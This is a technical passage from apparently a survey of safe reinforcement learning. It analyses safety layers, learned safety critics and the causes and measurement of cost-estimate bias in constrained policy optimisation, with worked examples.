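A safety layer on top of the policy then replaces the proposed action a with the closest action whose predicted value is within the limit C. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the correction has a closed form:

a\* = a − κg, where κ = max( 0, (z + gᵀa − C) / gᵀg )

Suppose a ball at position 0.85 must stay below 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.1 and the policy proposes a velocity of 1. The predicted position is 0.95, so κ = 0.05/0.01 = 5 and the layer lowers the velocity to 0.5. If the ball actually moves twice as far as predicted, it ends at 0.95. Dalal and colleagues set the limit at 0.9 in their experiments, but the real boundary was at 1, so an error of this size would not take the ball past it.

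The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. The network trains on recorded next values, so its targets contain no other estimates, unlike a cost critic's bootstrapped targets. But it predicts only one step ahead, which is too late for a vehicle that needs ten steps to brake. Dalal and colleagues restrict their claim to physical systems in which an adjustment over one or a few steps can prevent a violation, given some slack in the limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) replaces the one-step limit with a Lyapunov condition, so that a similar layer can enforce a cumulative budget.

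### Rejecting actions by predicted risk

A critic can instead learn to predict failures several steps ahead. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, Safety Q-functions for RL (SQRL). In SQRL, a failure such as a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The critic Q̂(s, a) estimates the discounted probability of failure after taking action a in state s. The agent samples several actions from its policy, discards those whose estimate exceeds a threshold ε, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

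A threshold on single actions is stricter than a budget on average cost. Any threshold ε below 1 rules out the courier's fast route altogether, as the almost-sure limit of 0.25 does. The Lyapunov condition limits action probabilities, so it still allows the fast route a quarter of the time.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that screening keeps every policy's discounted failure probability within ε during training on a new task. The proof assumes that the critic is correct, that its earlier data cover every state and action the agent later encounters, that a safe action always exists, and that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with probability above ε. They say their experiments do not rely on these assumptions.

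Discounting also weakens the theorem's guarantee. With their usual settings, a discount factor of 0.7 and a risk threshold of ε = 0.1, a robot with a 4% chance of falling at every step has a discounted risk of about 0.085, which is below the threshold. Yet it would fall in 98% of 100-step episodes. A fall that is certain to happen seven steps ahead has a discounted risk of only 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08, so the action leading to it would pass even with a perfect critic.

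Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the same kind of critic to switch between two policies. The task policy learns only from reward, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the estimated risk. In outline:

```
at every step, in state s:
    a ← action proposed by the task policy
    if Q̂(s, a) > ε:
        a ← action chosen by the recovery policy
    take action a
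    store s, a, the cost and the next state
    update the critic and both policies
```

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the critic and the recovery policy train on the action the robot took, while the task policy trains on the action it proposed, paired with what happened after the replacement. Without this relabelling, the task policy would never learn that proposing a risky action leads to a recovery manoeuvre, and might keep proposing it. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

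Screening can prevent the first overrun, which a multiplier λ starting at 0 cannot do. But it compares the critic's risk estimate with a threshold ε, so it is affected by estimates that are consistently too high or too low, an error that almost cancels in CPO. If the critic outputs half the true risk, a threshold of 0.1 allows actions with a true risk of up to 0.2. Measured violations would raise λ, but they do not lower ε, so they help only if they improve the critic.

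### A critic that is right about 95% of actions

Suppose a robot has 100 possible actions in some state, of which 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe, and the critic correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It approves 76 safe actions and one unsafe action, and rejects the other 23. If the task policy proposes actions at random and the recovery policy always replaces a rejected action with a safe one, the robot acts unsafely 1% of the time, compared with 20% without the screen.

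Training changes which actions the task policy proposes. Suppose each unsafe action earns a reward of 10, as crossing the hazard does, and each safe action earns 8. If the critic rejects a proposal, a recovery action replaces it and earns at most 8. The unsafe action that the critic wrongly approves earns 10, so the task policy learns to propose it every time. The rate of unsafe behaviour in this state rises from 1% to 100%, although the critic still classifies 95 of the 100 actions correctly.

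If a safety critic misses each unsafe action independently with probability 0.05, the probability that it approves at least one of a state's n unsafe actions is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5% for one unsafe action, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. A policy that always takes the most rewarding approved action could therefore act unsafely in up to about 64% of states with twenty unsafe actions.

Assuming independent errors overstates the problem within one state, because a neural network tends to make similar errors on similar actions. If all twenty errors occurred together, the critic would err in only 5% of states. But the policy also influences which states the robot visits. If ten routes lead to the goal and each passes one hazard, the chance that the critic approves a crossing on at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and training the policy to maximize reward can favor that route.

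The argument depends on unsafe actions earning more reward than safe ones. If reward were unrelated to safety, the highest-reward action among the 77 approved would be unsafe only 1.3% of the time. But there is little need to screen actions in a task where safe actions earn as much reward as unsafe ones.

If the critic keeps learning, each wrongly approved action eventually produces a cost, which raises the critic's estimate. This correction requires a violation, and the policy may then switch to another wrongly approved action. When the critic wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot never takes it, so the action produces no evidence to correct the estimate.

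A critic therefore has to be accurate for the actions a trained policy will propose, but its training data may contain few of them. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this mismatch in filters for robots that work from camera images. The critic learns from actions chosen by a safety policy, which may never grasp the bag the robot is supposed to move. It then has to evaluate actions such as dragging the bag along a table. Dalal and colleagues saw a related effect when they collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode. Their network predicted more accurately than when they drew a new action at every step, but the resulting safety layer performed worse.

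### What the experiments supplied in advance

All four methods had fewer reported violations than the alternatives in their main experiments, but three of them had already learned about danger from data that the violation counts exclude.

| Method | Data before the main training | Reported safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov methods | none, with a randomised starting policy | policies stayed within budget after the first feasible one |
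| Linear safety layer | 1,000 episodes of random actions per task | no violations in four tasks, ten runs each |
| SQRL | 50,000 to 1,000,000 steps on an easier task | falls about 1% of the time on a bridge and 5% on a walking robot |
| Recovery RL | 20,000 steps for one manipulation task | 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, over six simulated tasks |

Chow and colleagues tested Lyapunov methods on a 25 × 25 grid where an agent had to reach a destination. Obstacles covered 30% of the grid. Each visit to an obstacle incurred a cost of 1, and the budget was 1 or 5. The agent received either its position or an image of the map. The Lyapunov methods usually earned more reward than a Lagrangian method with a carefully chosen fixed multiplier, and broke the constraint less often. The guarantee requires a feasible baseline, so it did not cover the first updates,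 because training started from a randomised policy. The grid was also an easy test of function approximation, with only 625 positions and four moves.

Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship. They counted violations in an evaluation episode after each training episode. The data-collection episodes ended at the time limit or at the first violation, so the zero in the table excludes any violations that occurred while the network was learning. The same learning algorithm with a penalty near the walls instead of the layer violated the constraints many times at all six penalty widths they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer learned to reach the target. This result is strong, but the setting suits the method because it has smooth dynamics, known boundaries and a margin inside each boundary.

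SQRL had the most preparation. Srinivasan and colleagues first trained a four-legged robot for 500,000 steps to walk at 0.3 metres per second, in a setting where falls were acceptable, and then raised the target speed to 0.4. The robot fell about 5% of the time in the second phase, and about three times as often when it used the same algorithm without a safety critic. A robot hand learning to rotate a cube had a million steps of preparation. It dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but performed the task better without screening.

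SQRL's critic could also be too cautious. Early in pre-training, it predicted failure for most actions and rejected safe ones that would have earned reward. To reduce this problem, Srinivasan and colleagues computed the critic's targets with actions from the unscreened policy, so the trained critic differs slightly from the one in their theorem. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared critics with the exact answer on a simple problem, a mass moving along a line. SQRL's learning rule identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. According to the same paper, Conservative Safety Critics, which a later section covers, are cautious only on average and not in every state.

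Thananjeyan and colleagues collected data before training by deliberately causing failures. In navigation tasks, they started the agent in various places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot had to lift one block without toppling others, they added noise to its movements near the block to make toppling likely. Recovery RL still did well on this task with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, but much worse with fewer than 1,000. Skipping pretraining on this data reduced performance far more than stopping the critic and recovery policy from learning afterwards.

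The Recovery RL comparison isolates the effect of the screening rule better than most, because every method except an unconstrained agent and one with a fixed reward penalty received the same critic architecture and advance data. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, Recovery RL achieved about three times the success-to-violation ratio of the next best method, though with only three runs per method. The ratio doesn't show the absolute number of violations, and in some simulated tasks another method was safer but completed the task less often.

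In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic's estimate had exceeded the threshold, but the replacement actions failed to prevent the harm. Wrong approvals on the final step were therefore not the main problem in these experiments, although an earlier wrong approval could have led the robot into a state where a violation was unavoidable. A recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the environment did much better at moving blocks than one that relied on the critic alone. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

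A safety critic with a higher discount factor flags possible failures earlier, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that setting the factor too high spread the estimated risk over both safe and unsafe states.

### Later filters

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) end the episode when predicted risk passes a threshold. Their classifier compares steps from episodes that ended in harm with steps from all episodes, because nobody can be sure that a given step would never lead to harm. They accept that an agent in an unknown environment will reach some unsafe states before the classifier learns to recognise them. Ending an episode early also requires that the agent can stop safely, which a drone in flight cannot do.

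In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) train a safety policy in simulation, freeze it, and let it take over when needed from a second policy that learns to reach goals. One of their two test systems is a drone. A critic predicts how quickly the safety policy can return the drone to a safe region. Recovery is impossible from some states, but because a neural network's output changes smoothly, the critic can give such a state nearly the same value as a recoverable one nearby. To counter this, they add a critic trained on a measure of the distance to failure and base the decision to switch policies on the worst predicted outcomes. They report very few mistakes in the goal-learning phase, which follows extensive practice in simulation.

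A policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, and keep proposing unsafe actions because the filter always catches them. Removing the filter after training would then be dangerous. Designers can add a safety term to the policy's objective so that it learns to propose acceptable actions, as SQRL does with a multiplier.

Some filters do not depend on a learned critic. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that learning is safe throughout if the filter is valid, meaning it carries a strict guarantee. The paper's rollout-based filter had no violations in five runs on each of two tasks. Such guarantees require prior knowledge, which a later section discusses.

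*FAITH* (2026), a method for systems with many state variables, learns a safety filter without requiring known dynamics or a ready-made safety function. Its critic estimates whether any sequence of actions could keep the system safe after the proposed action, instead of predicting the current policy's failures. A separate backup actor supplies the low-harm actions used in the critic's training targets. When no action passes the test, the filter favours the one with the least predicted harm. The task policy learns from reward alone. The paper describes the critic's approval as a practical estimate, not a formal certificate, because approximation errors and the discount factor can move the learned boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

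## Why cost estimates are wrong early in training

A learned boundary between safe and unsafe actions can be wrong in either direction, but papers on constrained reinforcement learning worry mostly about cost estimates that are too low. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, call such estimates a key factor behind violations during training. The argument has four premises:

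1. The algorithm checks the constraint with an estimate of the cumulative cost.
2. Early in training, this estimate is inaccurate.
3. The errors tend to make it too low.
4. An estimate that is too low leads the agent to violate the constraint.

Each premise is true of some algorithms and tasks but not of all. The hardest part to settle is whether the cost estimates tend to be too low.

### How much depends on the critic

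Action screens and Wu and colleagues' off-policy formulation rely entirely on a critic to check the constraint, while CPO and OmniSafe's Lagrangian methods need one only to compare actions.

Some newer methods depend on the critic more heavily. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) removes the multiplier's lag by solving for λ again at every update. The method, CVPO, samples states from the replay buffer and several actions in each state, and uses the critics' estimates to compute the λ that keeps the average cost within a threshold. It then trains the policy to imitate the reweighted actions. If the courier's critic estimates the cost of the fast route as 0.2 instead of 1, the exact solution is λ = 0 from the first update. The proof that this step is optimal treats the critics' outputs as given, and Liu and colleagues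 list better estimates of future violations as future work.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, use the critic to limit how far the agent departs from its policy when exploring. If exploring raises the estimated cost, the limit is the unused budget divided by the rate at which the estimated cost rises, up to a maximum. Suppose the budget is 10, the true cost is 8 and it rises by 4 per unit of departure. With accurate estimates, the agent may depart by (10 − 8)/4 = 0.5. If the critic estimates both the cost and its rate of increase at half their true values, the limit becomes (10 − 4)/2 = 3, and a departure of 3 raises the true cost to 20. The maximum shrinks when recently recorded costs exceed the budget, but only after the agent has incurred them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not effectively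 control the cost of exploration while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training.

### Level and order

A very inaccurate reward critic can still lead to a good policy if it ranks the actions correctly. Suppose the courier's reward critic underestimates both routes by 5, giving 5 and 1 instead of 10 and 6. The fast route is still better by 4, so the error doesn't change the policy. A cost critic that underestimates both routes by 0.2 also preserves the difference between them, but it estimates a policy's cost as p − 0.2 instead of p. The budget of 0.25 then appears to allow p = 0.45, which puts the true cost 80% over budget.

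Errors of scale have a similar effect. The table shows what happens if the courier's cost, as estimated by the critic, equals the whole budget. The critic correctly gives the slow route a cost of 0.

| Estimated cost of the fast route | Highest p allowed | True expected cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 6.5 |
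| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 6.1 |

An estimate of 0.5 doubles the true expected cost that the constraint allows, and an estimate of 0.25 or less removes the constraint. An estimate of 2 reduces the courier's return by only 0.5, and no overestimate can reduce it by more than 1, because the slow route is always available. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) draws the same contrast between reward and cost critics for agents that learn only from stored data.

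The contrast needs two qualifications. First, a small error can change the order of two nearly equal actions, and *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025) notes that even accurate value functions can lead to bad policies when the discount factor is close to 1. Second, the size of the reward differences matters once a multiplier weighs them against cost. If the reward critic estimated the fast route's advantage as 40 instead of 4, λ would have to pass 40 before the slow route looked better. With a step size of 1 and measured costs, this would take 54 fast trips instead of six. The reward error prolongs the violation but doesn't change the limit.

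A low cost estimate also does no harm if the agent cannot earn more reward by taking more risk. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a simulated humanoid incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. None of the comparison methods taught it to walk that fast, so its costs stayed near zero. Low estimates are also only one of several causes of violations. The courier with a running multiplier exceeded the budget even though every estimate was correct.

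### Rare events

If a harmful event happens in 1% of episodes, the probability that it never appears in a batch of 100 episodes is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A critic trained on a batch without the event has no data about the harm, and changing the network or learning rate cannot make up for that. The agent needs about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

Suppose an unsafe event has a cost of 100 and occurs in 1% of episodes, so the true expected cost is 1 per episode. Over a batch of 100 episodes, the average recorded cost is 0 with probability 0.37, exactly 1 with probability 0.37, and 2 or more with probability 0.26. This average is unbiased because the overestimates balance the zeros, but an algorithm that updates after every batch will often estimate the policy's cost as 0.

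Rare events make costs hardest to estimate when a policy is already nearly safe. In Li and colleagues' driving tasks, a collision has a cost of 10 and the limit is 0.01, so without discounting, a policy exactly at the limit crashes once in 1,000 episodes. An agent would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one crash. Early in training, crashes are common. In the overtaking scenario, SAC-Lagrangian had 1,570 unsafe events in about half a million steps, which gives a critic many examples to learn from. Rarity therefore explains early errors only in tasks where even an untrained agent seldom has an unsafe event.

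### A new network starts near zero

A new network with the usual random weights outputs values close to zero. This is harmless in a reward critic, because all actions get about the same value, but in a cost critic an output of zero means that the policy is perfectly safe and uses none of its cost budget.

The start-up error takes time to disappear. If a robot spends 2.5% of its steps in a hazard, spread evenly, and each of those steps has a cost of 1, its true discounted cost is 2.5 at a discount factor of 0.99. A critic that starts at zero estimates 0.025 after the first backup and 2.5 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ) after k backups. It takes 69 backups to reach half the true value.

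In practice, the cost estimate takes longer to approach the true value, because many off-policy methods compute the critic's targets with a slowly changing copy of the critic, called the target network. Liu and colleagues move this copy 0.5% of the way towards the trained critic at each update. Even if the trained critic matched its targets exactly after every update, the estimate would need about 14,000 updates to reach half the true value and 46,000 to reach 90%. With one update per step and 1,000 steps per episode, that is about 14 and 46 episodes. During this period, an algorithm that sets λ from the critic's estimate applies too small a penalty or none.

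This calculation is only a guide, because a real network's first outputs are only roughly zero, and it generalises between states, which can make its estimates rise faster or overshoot. A designer could also initialise the network with high outputs. Still, the calculation shows that a critic can underestimate costs in the first episodes even without noise.

### Bootstrapping and a moving policy

Bootstrapping passes errors from one state to the next. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, write out how they accumulate. Let δ be the amount by which the critic's estimate falls short of its own target at some step. Applied to cost, their formula is:

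Q̂ᶜ(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ( cₜ − δₜ ) ]

The critic therefore estimates the future cost minus all future shortfalls. If γ = 0.99 and the estimate falls short by 0.01 at every step, the total error is 1, which is 40% of the true value of 2.5 in the example above. Each update reduces the shortfall only on a small sample of records, with no guarantee that it shrinks in other states. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Boyan and Moore, 1994) had already shown that combining backups with function approximation can produce an entirely wrong policy even in very benign problems. But bootstrapping amplifies overestimates as well as underestimates, so it cannot by itself explain why cost estimates would tend to be too low.

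The critic's estimates also lag behind the true cost because the policy keeps changing. Suppose the courier's probability of taking the fast route rises by 0.02 per round, and the critic closes 10% of the gap to the current cost each round. The estimate settles 0.2 below the true cost, so when it reaches the budget of 0.25, the true cost is 0.45. If the probability were falling at the same speed, the estimate would be 0.2 too high. A lagging critic is therefore likely to underestimate costs when a robot becomes dangerous only once it learns to move, as Achiam and colleagues' ant did. When training makes an unsafe robot safer, the same lag produces overestimates.

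Fujimoto and colleagues recommend delaying policy updates until the value estimate has settled. This reduces the critic's lag behind the policy, but the critic's estimates can settle only for states in its training data.

### Records from other policies

The records that train an off-policy critic may differ greatly from what the current policy encounters. Suppose the critic cannot distinguish two similar states, one with a cost value of 4 and the other with a cost value of 0. If 2% of the replay buffer's records of these states come from the dangerous one, the critic learns the average, 0.08. A new policy that heads straight for the goal might be in the dangerous state 30% of the time, so its true average is 1.2, fifteen times the estimate. If the buffer instead held mainly early crashes and the new policy avoided them, the estimate would be too high.

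Wu and colleagues argue that this mismatch from using old records makes value errors larger in off-policy methods, and that taking a minimum then produces a stronger downward bias because the errors are larger.

### A discounted critic and an undiscounted budget

A critic can be exactly right and still lead the algorithm to accept an infeasible policy, if the threshold does not match what the critic measures. Liu and colleagues convert a budget d for an episode of T steps into a threshold for a discounted critic:

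threshold = d(1 − γᵀ) / ( T(1 − γ) )

With an episode length of T = 1,000 steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an undiscounted budget of 25 per episode becomes a discounted budget of 2.5. This conversion assumes that violations are equally likely at every step, and it can be badly wrong when they are not.

Two hypothetical robots each spend 50 steps per episode in a hazard, twice the budget. The first spreads these steps across the second half of the episode, so its discounted cost from the starting state is only about 0.07. The second starts inside the hazard and leaves after 50 steps, which gives a discounted cost of about 39.5. A check at the starting state would miss the first robot's late harm and pass it, but would reject the second. Some algorithms instead average the critic's output over all the states that the policy visits. This average is about 5 for the first robot, which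 correctly fails. It is only 1.1 for the second, which passes despite its early harm because just 50 of its 1,000 states have any cost ahead.

### The bias from taking a minimum

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a reason why estimates can lean in one direction even when the noise does not. They studied Q-learning, an off-policy method whose target uses the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next state. For an agent that tries to minimise cost, the corresponding target uses the lowest:

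c + γ · min Q̂ᶜ(s′, a′)

where the minimum is over the actions a′.

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and the estimate of each is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability. There are four equally likely combinations. In three of them at least one estimate is 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5, and in the fourth both are 1.5. The expected minimum is:

(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 4 = 0.75

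Each estimate is correct on average, but the lower of the two is on average 0.25 too low.

Thrun and Schwartz assumed that errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n actions of equal true cost, the smallest error exceeds x only if all n errors do, which has probability ((ε − x)/2ε)ⁿ. Integrating this probability from −ε to ε gives 2ε/(n + 1), and the expected smallest error is:

−ε + 2ε/(n + 1) = −ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

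For ε = 0.5, this is about −0.17 with two actions and −0.41 with ten. Evenly spread noise produces a smaller bias than the ±0.5 example because most errors are less extreme. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) restates the result and adds that errors from any source, not just random noise, can push the selected value away from the truth, even if the estimates are correct on average.

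The formula gives the largest bias that evenly spread errors can cause, which occurs when all actions are equally good. If the error ranges of the best and next-best actions do not overlap, there is no bias. For the robot at the edge of the hazard, crossing has a cost value of 4.96 and going round has 1.98, so noise of ±0.5 never changes which is lower. Thrun and Schwartz expect the bias to be close to its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to almost equally good positions. Steering a robot between hazards fits this description. On open floor, where the true cost is 0, a network that cannot output negative numbers cannot underestimate the cost.

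The bias accumulates over repeated backups. With noise of only ±0.05 and two equal actions at every step, each target is about 0.0165 too low after discounting. Over a long episode with γ = 0.99, the shortfall approaches 1.65, two thirds of the true value of 2.5. Thrun and Schwartz saw errors of this kind in a simulated robot task with a maximum reward of 1, where the values learned by one type of network were often too high by 10 or more.

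### When the policy does the minimising

Actor-critic methods take no explicit minimum, since the policy supplies the next action. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that training the policy on the critic's output can have the same effect. Their proof concerns reward, but it works for cost with the inequalities reversed. Starting from the current policy, take one small step that lowers the critic's estimate of the cost and, separately, one that lowers the true cost. Call the resulting policies π̂ and π\*. Then, for the average cost:

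estimate(π̂) ≤ estimate(π\*) ≤ truth(π\*) ≤ truth(π̂)

The first inequality holds because the step to π̂ follows the estimate, and the last because the step to π\* follows the true cost. For the middle one, we assume that the critic does not overestimate the cost of π\*, which is true of an unbiased critic. The critic therefore underestimates the cost of π̂, the policy the agent will use, or at best gets it right.

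Gao and colleagues apply this result to constrained reinforcement learning. The proof covers deterministic policies and small steps, but not a critic whose estimates are already too high.

This underestimation also requires the policy to be minimising cost. In a Lagrangian method, this happens only if λ is above 0, as Wu and colleagues state, and the strength of the effect depends on λ. Suppose again that two actions have a true cost of 1 and errors of ±0.5, but one earns 2 more reward. At λ = 1, the difference in estimated cost is never large enough to change the choice, so the agent always takes the more rewarding action, whose estimated cost is correct on average. At λ = 4, the agent switches when the more rewarding action has an estimated cost of 1.5 and the other has 0.5, and the expected estimate for the chosen action falls to 0.75.

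Many Lagrangian runs start with λ = 0, so minimisation bias cannot explain their first violations. In methods that set λ from the critic, the bias can also shrink over time, because λ falls once the estimated cost drops below the budget, and a smaller λ puts less downward pressure on the estimate. Minimisation bias is therefore a better explanation for violations that persist near the budget than for those in the first few episodes, which are more likely caused by the near-zero start, the lag and the lack of data.

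Applying a common technique from reward learning to the cost critic could make its estimates worse. To counter overestimated rewards, Fujimoto and colleagues train two critics and use the lower of their outputs in the target. They accept that this may underestimate rewards, because the policy avoids actions with low estimated reward and so does not spread the error. Using the lower output for costs is dangerous because it can make unsafe actions look safe. For example, if the true cost is 1 and each critic independently outputs 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the lower output averages 0.75 and the higher averages 1.25.

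### Critics with no minimum in their targets

The targets of on-policy critics contain no minimum. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly notes that the targets of two learning rules, TD(λ) and Sarsa(λ), contain no maximum, and concludes that these rules should not suffer from the overestimation seen in Q-learning. It reports that its best agent for a version of Tetris learned good estimates in episodes of average length.

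Gao and colleagues derive the downward bias from a Q-learning target with a minimum and from deterministic policy updates. But they also report low estimates for CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, which are on-policy and use neither. The standard cost-critic update, as they write it later in the paper, averages over the next state and has no minimum. Their derivation therefore does not explain their measurements, even if the measurements are right.

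An on-policy critic could underestimate costs for several other reasons. One is that its estimates start near zero, but this error fades quickly. If the critic's targets mix recorded costs and estimates with the coefficient of 0.95 that Spoor and colleagues use, and γ = 0.99, each complete refit leaves about 83% of the previous shortfall, so the shortfall halves in about four rounds. The critic can also lag behind a rising cost, and this error can last longer because it persists for as long as the policy keeps getting riskier.

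CPO also selects each new policy using the same finite batch of records it uses to predict that policy's cost, so it favours actions that happened to incur little cost in that batch. This has a similar effect to taking a minimum over estimated costs, and the predicted cost of the new policy tends to be too low, as in the example with two actions. But the next batch consists of fresh episodes, so a critic trained on it inherits the error only through the bootstrapped part of its targets.

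A network may also underestimate the cost of a dangerous state by averaging it with similar safe ones. If it gives the same output for one state with a cost of 10 and nine similar states with a cost of 0, the best output is 1, which is 9 too low in the dangerous state and 1 too high in each of the others. Gao and colleagues are mainly concerned with such high-cost regions, where an agent may explore because the estimate is too low. But any measurement of bias depends on the states chosen, because this network severely underestimates cost in the dangerous state while its average error across all ten is zero.

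### How the errors correct themselves

As with action screens, an agent corrects a low cost estimate by incurring the cost, and for the courier we can calculate how far this exceeds the budget. If the critic estimates the fast route's cost as ĉ, the courier takes it with probability 0.25/ĉ, or once every ĉ/0.25 episodes on average. Over those episodes the budget allows a total cost of ĉ, but the trip incurs a cost of 1. Each fast trip therefore exceeds the budget by 1 − ĉ, the same amount as the critic's error.

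Suppose ĉ starts at 0.5 and each fast trip removes 10% of the error. The overruns are 0.5, 0.45, 0.405 and so on, and they add up to 5. In general, the total is the initial error divided by the learning rate. A higher learning rate would reduce the total, but would also make the critic more sensitive to noise when costs vary from trip to trip.

If ĉ starts at 2, the courier takes the fast route only once in eight episodes, so the correction is slower, and the courier leaves a total of 10 units of budget unused during it. The estimate still recovers because a randomising courier never abandons the fast route completely. A screen prevents the agent from taking the actions it rejects, so an overestimate lasts unless learning in similar states happens to change it.

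Lagrangian methods correct overestimated costs only some of the time. When an agent is well under budget, λ falls and the agent eventually tries actions it used to avoid. But λ depends on the policy's total cost, not on the cost in any one place. If a robot spends its whole budget on one shortcut, λ stays high enough to keep it away from a second shortcut whose risk the critic overestimates, and the robot may never learn that the second is safer.

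The same asymmetry appears in ordinary reinforcement learning with the signs reversed. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimated rewards to overestimated ones because the policy avoids actions with underestimated rewards, but seeks out actions with overestimated rewards and spreads their errors through bootstrapping. With costs, the agent seeks out actions with underestimated costs. This makes underestimates more dangerous at first, but taking those actions also produces the data that corrects them. Over a long run, the remaining errors are therefore more likely to be overestimates in places the agent no longer visits.

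Early experience can also make an agent overestimate risk. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small grid-world island without stepping into water, which ended the episode with a penalty. They switched at random between four versions of the map so that the agent could not memorise a route. After its early failures, the agent gave almost every state a low value, whether or not water was near. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the 100-step limit, and did not reliably reach the goal. When Mani and colleagues added each square's distance from the nearest water to the agent's input, it learned to tell risky squares from safe ones, explored more of the island and found good routes.

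This experiment counts against the general claim that early cost estimates tend to be too low. It does not show that cost critics in constrained methods overestimate, because the agent had a fixed penalty and a single critic, with no budget or separate cost. SQRL's safety critic, which predicted failure for most actions early in pre-training, is a closer case. In both, the agents failed often before they had learned much, and their networks generalised from those failures to safe states and actions. Where an untrained agent rarely comes to harm, the near-zero initial estimates and the lack of recorded costs push estimates too low instead. The direction of the early error thus seems to depend on how often an untrained agent incurs costs in the task, which an engineer can check by running a few hundred random episodes in a simulator.

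## Measured errors in cost estimates and their link to violations

A simulator also lets researchers measure the critic's error directly. They pause training, hold the policy fixed and run many fresh episodes with it. The average discounted cost of those episodes approximates the true cost value, and the bias is the difference:

bias = critic's estimate − average discounted cost of the fresh episodes

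If the critic estimates a cost of 2 and the fresh episodes average 2.5, the bias is −0.5, so the critic underestimates the cost by a fifth.

### How reliable the measurement is

Episodes vary, so the average cost of the fresh ones is only an estimate of the true cost. If the discounted cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 5, the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.5, as large as the bias in the example. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error is about 0.16. Wu and colleagues use 100 episodes per measurement and Gao and colleagues use 1,000. At 1,000 steps per episode, each of Gao and colleagues' measurements takes a million steps, a tenth of a whole training run in their experiments.

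When harm is rare, a small sample can hide an underestimate. The previous section's event costs 100 and occurs in 1% of episodes, so the expected cost is 1 per episode. If the critic estimates 0.5, its estimate is too low, but about 37% of samples of 100 episodes don't include the event. In those samples the measured cost is 0, and the critic appears to overestimate by 0.5. A sample of 1,000 episodes almost always includes the event.

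The critic's output and the measured cost must also refer to the same states. The previous section described a robot that starts inside a hazard and leaves after 50 steps. Its cost value is 39.5 at the start but averages 1.1 over all the states it visits. If a researcher averaged a perfect critic's output over the visited states and compared the result with the cost from the start, the critic would appear to underestimate the cost by about 38. For the robot whose hazards all come in the second half of the episode, the same mistake would produce an apparent overestimate of almost 5. Gao and colleagues compare estimated and true values for the same states. Wu and colleagues use the discounted cost of whole episodes as the true value, but do not specify the states at which they evaluate the critic.

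### Three reports of underestimation

| Study | Algorithms | True cost measured from | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | SAC-Lagrangian | 100 fresh episodes | severe underestimation on two example tasks |
| Gao and colleagues | CPO and PID Lagrangian | 1,000 fresh episodes | consistent, significant underestimation during training in several environments |
| Li and colleagues | five off-policy methods | recorded evaluation episodes | underestimation early in training on navigation tasks |

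All three papers plot the bias over training but give no numerical values for it, so "severe" and "significant" are the researchers' descriptions of their curves.

The SAC-Lagrangian result is the least surprising of the three, because the policy minimises the estimated cost and the critic learns from old data. Wu and colleagues found poor constraint satisfaction in the same runs.

Wu and colleagues' own method, CAL, trains several cost critics that differ only in their initial weights, and adds a multiple of the critics' disagreement to their average estimate. They report in a footnote that this raised the estimate above the measured cost from early in training on a task with a hopping robot, but not at first on a navigation task with sparse costs, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning from sparse costs. Critics trained on the same records can all miss the same hazard, in which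 case their disagreement does not reveal it.

Gao and colleagues extend the claim to on-policy methods, where the link to violations is less direct. CPO and the PID Lagrangian method take the overall level of cost from finished episodes, so the critic's errors matter mainly when they differ between states or actions. Gao and colleagues plot the bias over time, which does not show whether it is larger near hazards.

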